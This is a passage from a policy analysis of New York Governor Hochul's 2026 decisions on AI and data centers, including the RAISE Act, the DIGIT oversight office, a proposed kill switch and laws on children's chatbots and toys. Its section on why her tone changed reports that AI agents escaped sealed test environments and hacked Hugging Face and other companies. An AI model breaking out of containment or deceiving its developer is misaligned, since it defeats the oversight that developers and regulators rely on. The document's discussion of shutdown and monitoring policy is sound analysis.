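The construction unions opposed the moratorium. Gary LaBarbera's Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 200,000 workers, liked the bill's labor standards but not its one-year halt. After Hochul signed the order, the plumbers' and pipefitters' union said it "kills good-paying union jobs". But most union members don't build data centers, and they pay electricity bills like everyone else. In Siena's poll, people in union households supported the moratorium by 58 to 20 percent, a wider margin than among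 other voters.

Contractors and developers agreed with the construction unions. The New York Building Congress' *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) accepted the need for "guardrails" but called a blanket moratorium the wrong tool. Trump called the order a "terrible decision" and said the taxes and jobs from data centers were "LIQUID GOLD" that would now go to other states.

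Environmental groups praised the pause but wanted Hochul to go further. Vanessa Fajans-Turner of Environmental Advocates NY told Newsday that the moratorium was a step in the right direction, and her group was among several that called on Hochul to sign the Legislature's bill.

Tech:NYC, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, shifted its position. On the day of the order, its president, Julie Samuels, said twelve months was "far too long" and would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. By October she called Hochul's position "pretty moderate" and preferred it to the bill. As with California's SB 53 a year earlier, the group came to favor the milder of two measures, though it might not have wanted either.

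### A campaign issue and a model for Democrats

Hochul featured the moratorium in advertisements and used it to distinguish herself from Bruce Blakeman, who opposed it. Blakeman accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses" and asked in a debate what she had been doing for the previous four years. She answered that she was "pro-technology, pro-innovation."

In August, voters called Hochul's moratorium the right decision by 52 to 25 percent, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (2026). The same poll found that 29 percent viewed AI favorably and 52 percent unfavorably. In September, 63 percent said they wouldn't want a data center near their area after the moratorium ended.

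There is less evidence that the issue won votes. Hochul's lead over Blakeman fell from 20 points in Siena's June poll to 10 points in August. Siena had switched from registered voters to likely voters, so the drop doesn't show that the moratorium hurt her, but there is no sign that it helped either. In an October Quinnipiac poll that Campbell cites, only 2 percent of likely voters said data centers mattered most to their choice, compared with 22 percent for the economy and 19 percent for the cost of living. The moratorium was probably more useful as an example of how she would hold down costs than as an issue in itself. Hochul won the election by about 20 points.

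In August, Hochul recommended her approach to other Democrats. Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* reports that she saw protecting constituents without demonizing business as the "thoughtful" course. "I want Democrats to win," she said, "and if this [approach] helps them, embrace it, right?" She also said she had not designed the policy with politics in mind.

The approach set her apart from the party's left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a national moratorium that would end only after Congress passed sweeping AI safety legislation. Hochul's order lets companies build again once the state finishes its study, under whatever rules the state has adopted, regardless of how safe their models are.

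### What each explanation would have predicted

If Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act mainly to keep AI investment in New York, she should have been even more reluctant to stop data centers. A company can avoid New York's permits by building its data center in Ohio, while a developer that serves New Yorkers is subject to the RAISE Act even if it moves. The threat to leave was therefore far more believable in 2026, but Hochul took the risk and predicted that companies would return "on our terms".

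That counts against the idea that fear of losing investment determines her AI policy. Economic interests could still explain the order in a narrower way. She may care more about AI companies' offices and startups, which the order did not restrict, than about data centers, and the state had few large data centers and therefore little existing business to lose.

Hochul halted data center permits less than four months before an election, when a hostile super PAC could have hurt her most. Industry pressure would more likely have led her to veto the bill and support new charges for data centers without a pause, which was close to what NetChoice wanted. Still, companies got milder terms than the Legislature had voted for. As with the RAISE Act, the industry seems to have influenced the details more than her decision to act. But a cautious politician might have chosen the same middle course without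 any lobbying.

Electoral politics best explains Hochul's change of mind. She said the number and size of the pending projects had helped persuade her, but more than 8 of the nearly 12 gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025, before she ruled out a moratorium in May. The obvious changes between May and July were that legislators passed their bill and a Siena poll found it popular. Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) had reported that Democrats wanted to address voters' concerns before November. A pause also fitted her promise to control costs.

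Hochul's wish for a common Democratic standard would not have led her to act first on data centers. When NetChoice urged New York to follow other states, she declined. The case for uniform rules is much weaker for data centers than for AI models, because a company sells the same model in every state but each data center is in only one. Her decision therefore doesn't show that her talk of a "unified benchmark" was insincere.

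Electricity prices are the main reason to be cautious about the comparison. In Siena's June poll, 77 percent of voters named the cost of living as one of the state's two most important issues. People worried about data centers can point to their monthly bills, while supporters of the RAISE Act's release ban had to describe a disaster that might never happen. Hochul therefore had much more to gain from confronting the industry in 2026. Her moratorium is good evidence that she will put AI investment at risk when voters fear higher bills, but much weaker evidence of what she would risk for AI safety.

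## Hochul's later decisions on AI safety

Hochul's later decisions on AI safety are a better guide to her views on frontier rules than her data center order is. By fall 2026 she was talking about frontier AI much as the sponsors of the June bill had, but as of early December she had not publicly proposed restoring anything her rewrite removed, including the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. She may have disliked strict frontier rules all along and changed only her tone, or she may have wanted to start with a modest law that the state could tighten later.

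### The September announcement

On 21 September, six weeks before the election, Hochul held a news conference in Manhattan to name Marc Gilman deputy director of DIGIT, the office that administers the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had led compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General James joined Hochul at the news conference.

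The sponsors had spent the previous December bargaining with Hochul's staff, so their presence suggests that they thought they could still work with her. Hochul also gained their approval, and they got attention for AI safety about five weeks before Gounardes introduced a stronger bill.

Hochul told reporters that AI was "changing at warp speed" and that the state had to try to get ahead of it. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called the announcement "a significant about-face". That fairly describes her tone, but most of the announcement was about carrying out the law she had already signed. The new part was a promise, reported in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), to explore ways to build on the RAISE Act in the coming months.

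Hochul had complained in December 2025 that the federal government was lagging behind, but her criticism of Trump was now sharper. She called his approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions" and mocked him for saying that "one high IQ President" could manage AI. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. Matching California was supposed to weaken that complaint, but the administration was still making it nine months later.

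On 29 September Hochul also held a meeting on AI's impact on the state, which CBS News covered in *New York's top leaders brainstorm AI policy recommendations*.

### What a kill switch would and wouldn't do

At the September event, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", a way to turn off a model in an emergency. A kill switch law could require companies to be able to shut down their own models, or it could let the government order a shutdown. A federal bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, takes the first approach and would require developers to "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system.

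A developer can easily turn off a chatbot that runs on its own servers. Stopping an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) is harder once it has broken into another company's computers, and the developer can't turn off copies that other people run from downloaded weights. A kill switch rule would therefore be most useful for agents that a company runs itself, and only if the company had to test the switch.

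A kill switch would not replace the release ban, because a switch limits damage after something has gone wrong. The ban would have required a developer to decide whether a model was too dangerous before outsiders could use it. A government-controlled switch would come closer to the June bill, which let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release.

Newsom's proposals already included kill switches, so Hochul was again moving in the same direction as California. Following California weakened New York's bill in 2025 but would make its law stricter in 2026. This suggests she is more likely trying to stay close to California than opposing strict rules on principle, though so far she has only raised the idea.

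### What DIGIT can and can't do

DIGIT will register large developers and receive their incident reports and quarterly risk assessments. The public can also report suspected incidents, according to WRFA. Each year the office must publish a summary of the incident reports, its observations on frontier model safety and any changes it recommends to the law. It can also write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

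DIGIT may share what it learns with other authorities. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) argues that New York could share confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. DIGIT is well placed to do this because it is part of the Department of Financial Services.

But the law doesn't let DIGIT block a release, limit a developer's computing power or require an outside audit. Developers must disclose who owns the company when they register, but they don't need approval for their models. Enforcing a developer's safety plan requires the attorney general to sue. DIGIT probably couldn't restore the release ban by regulation either, because New York agencies can't make rules beyond the powers legislators gave them, and legislators removed the ban.

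Gilman became DIGIT's first full-time hire nine months after Hochul signed the June bill and just over three months before enforcement was due to begin. Department of Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, and Hochul promised more full-time hires in the following weeks and months. Her announcement gave no staffing target or budget. Fees from large developers will fund the office, which protects it from ordinary state budget cuts. But only a handful of companies will pay those fees, so each will have a strong reason to object if the office grows.

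A small staff can log incident reports and follow up on late filings, but judging whether OpenAI or Anthropic has correctly assessed a new model's risks takes specialists who could earn far more at those companies.

### The research center

Some of that expertise could come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, the Binghamton University center that Tom Secunda's group of donors helped fund. Hochul launched it on 10 November, a week after the election. Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia, are its interim co-directors. Its scientists will stay at their own institutions and use Empire AI's computers to test advanced models, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. They will also work with DIGIT at the state's request. Hell Gate's *Can New York Rein in AI and Profit From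 It, Too?* (2026) reports that they will assess the safety plans that developers write under the RAISE Act.

At the launch, Hochul said the stakes were too high to "simply take AI companies at their word". The law she chose can fairly be criticized for doing that, because it mostly requires companies to describe their own risks and then follow their own plans.

The center can check those descriptions only in part. Its researchers can test any model that the public can use or download, but New York's law requires no outside audit, so they will probably need a company's permission to test a model before release. If they found that a new model was dangerous, the attorney general could use the finding to argue that the company had misled the public about its risks, but the state could not use it to stop the release.

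The center is weak evidence that Hochul changed her mind during 2026. Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) notes that she had announced it in January, which was months before that summer's AI incidents. But the emphasis may have shifted. In January SUNY described a center for "foundational technical research" into AI safety, while in November Hochul's office put independent testing first.

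The January date suggests that Hochul took the dangers of frontier AI seriously within weeks of weakening the RAISE Act. But funding research places no requirements on AI companies, so a governor who opposed strict rules could easily support it.

### Two laws for children and a veto

Hochul has been more willing to restrict AI products for children. On 28 October, six days before the election, she signed a law on companion chatbots that Bores and State Senator Kristen Gonzalez had sponsored. For users under 18, it prohibits chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. According to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, it also targets bots that pretend to be human, build emotional relationships with minors or discourage them from seeking help from trusted adults. The attorney general can enforce the law.

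"There've been too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped," Hochul said (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). The new law addresses the harms that worried the parents who wrote to her in December 2025 far more directly than either version of the RAISE Act does.

On 24 November she signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in AI chatbots, such as talking dolls, stuffed animals and robots (King 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). Hochul said some of these toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The ban takes effect after the holiday shopping season, with penalties that can reach $15,000 a day for each violation (FingerLakes1.com staff 2026, *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York*). At that rate, the penalty for a single continuing violation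 could exceed the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum for a first violation by its 67th day.

The toy ban is in one way stricter than the release ban that Hochul removed. It applies to every toy of this kind, including those no one has shown to be dangerous, whereas the June bill would have blocked only frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. So Hochul doesn't object to banning AI products as such. But it is much easier to tell which toys contain a chatbot than which frontier models are too dangerous to release.

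Four days before the toy ban, Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI platforms to display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel had introduced it after Meta's chatbot falsely claimed in 2024 that several state lawmakers, including the two of them, had faced sexual harassment allegations. Legislators passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it and warned that it might be unconstitutional, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on the bill.

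In her veto message, Hochul objected to an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". The bill would have covered artistic and expressive content that nobody expects to be factual, and forcing a company to attach a message to such content may violate the First Amendment.

This objection is partly convincing. Courts often let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, and a warning that a chatbot makes mistakes seems to qualify. The warning makes less sense on a tool for writing fantasy stories, but legislators could have exempted such tools in a chapter amendment, which Hochul often negotiates. She had also accepted much heavier disclosure duties in the RAISE Act, though for far fewer companies. The constitutional problem may therefore have been a real reason for her decision, but not the only one. Vanel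 told Campbell that he hoped to reach a compromise with Hochul next year.

The veto followed the lobbying, but OpenAI had little to lose from the bill because ChatGPT already shows such a warning. The terms of service for Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, mention the risk, but the screen where people type does not. The bill would not have addressed catastrophic risk, so the veto is better evidence that Hochul will side with technology companies against a broad rule than that she opposes rules for frontier developers.

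### The record before and after the election

| Date in 2026 | What Hochul did | Election of 3 November | Binding on frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Announced DIGIT and the research center | Before | No |
| 27 March | Signed the amended RAISE Act | Before | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
| 14 July | Paused permits for the largest data centers | Before | Only if they want to build one; no rules for models |
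| 21 September | Named Gilman and raised the kill switch | Before | No |
| 29 September | Held a meeting on AI's impact | Before | No |
| 28 October | Signed the law on children's chatbots | Before | Yes, if they offer such chatbots to minors; no catastrophic-risk rules |
| 10 November | Launched the research center | After | No |
| 20 November | Vetoed the accuracy warnings | After | No; the bill would have bound those with generative AI platforms |
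| 24 November | Signed the AI toy ban | After | Only if they make or sell such toys |
| 24 November | Promised to make AI regulation a theme of her next State of the State address | After | No |

Only the amended RAISE Act required frontier developers to take any action on catastrophic risk, and Hochul had settled its terms by December 2025. Since March, her actions on those risks have been limited to appointments, research and statements of interest.

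### Why her tone changed

One possible reason is that AI agents had started escaping from test environments. In July a swarm of agents broke out of a company's internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Agents from other developers also broke out of supposedly sealed tests and hacked companies. When Hochul wrote her redline, she could have regarded loss of control as mostly hypothetical. By September it was in the news, and when the research center launched in November, Morrisett said its research topics would include ways to prevent such escapes.

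However, Hochul has not publicly asked legislators to broaden the law's reporting requirement, an obvious change to propose if the escapes had changed her mind about the law. The June bill would have required companies to report when a model acted on its own in a way that gave evidence of an increased risk of catastrophe, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended law, a company would probably not have to report an escape like the one in July unless the model had deceived its developer.

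The warning Hochul herself cited came from the heads of several major AI companies, who had called for an industrywide slowdown early in September. At her event, she said that the people building the most powerful systems were "sounding the alarm" and that the president should respond. Their warning could reasonably persuade a governor, since those executives know more than she does about what their models can do. It also made stricter rules politically safer for her, because trade groups would find it harder to call her hostile to AI when leading AI companies wanted to slow down too. Her 2025 rewrite had likewise brought New York closer to rules the companies were willing to accept.

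Public opinion was also shifting, and by August more than half of likely voters in New York viewed AI unfavorably. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the stronger bill, told StateScoop that a former Anthropic employee's viral posts had made the dangers of advanced AI "almost like a kitchen table discussion". Public opinion probably explains the children's laws better than it explains DIGIT, which few voters will have heard of. In an October op-ed, *New York still needs more AI regulation* (2026), Gonzalez had also urged Hochul to sign the chatbot bill.

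Within three weeks of the 3 November election, Hochul launched the research center, banned the toys and promised more regulation, which suggests that she had not changed her tone only to win votes. Of her decisions in that period, only the veto fits a retreat. But three weeks is a short test, and she would have looked foolish if she had reversed herself right after campaigning against unchecked data centers. Her campaign had also focused on data centers rather than frontier safety. The election may have influenced the timing of the September event more than her views on AI.

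The escapes and the executives' warnings explain the timing of the change better than the election does. Every governor also heard about them at the same time, which may be why Hochul and Newsom both brought up the idea of kill switches in the same month. This doesn't show what she believed in December 2025, before the escapes and warnings.

### Who wants to restore what she removed

Legislators, not Hochul, have proposed restoring some of what the rewrite removed. At the end of October, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced what they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. It would therefore apply to a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, as the June bill would have but Hochul's version does not.

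The bill would have state-licensed examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Snyder told StateScoop he thought this was needed because, after the Hugging Face incident, outside researchers had only a few days and limited access to company information for their review. DIGIT could limit the computing a developer uses for training or automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York, which would restore much of the power lost when the release ban was removed.

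Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader. A first violation lasting ten days could cost $10 million, the maximum for a first violation under the June bill.

No published account of the bill reports that Hochul supports it. It was still in the Senate Rules Committee in November, and the legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again in January. Hochul usually gives her State of the State address that month, and when she signed the toy ban she said that AI regulation would be a key topic (Wilson, 2026, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*). If she asked for the power to stop a dangerous release, that would be the best evidence yet that she is willing to tighten the law.

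It would be weaker evidence that she had planned to tighten the law from the start. The amended law makes tightening easier, because DIGIT can write regulations and must report any changes it recommends. But the sponsors won DIGIT in negotiations, and no account of her redline mentions it. The sponsors described the law as "a new floor for AI safety" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), while Hochul called it a benchmark.
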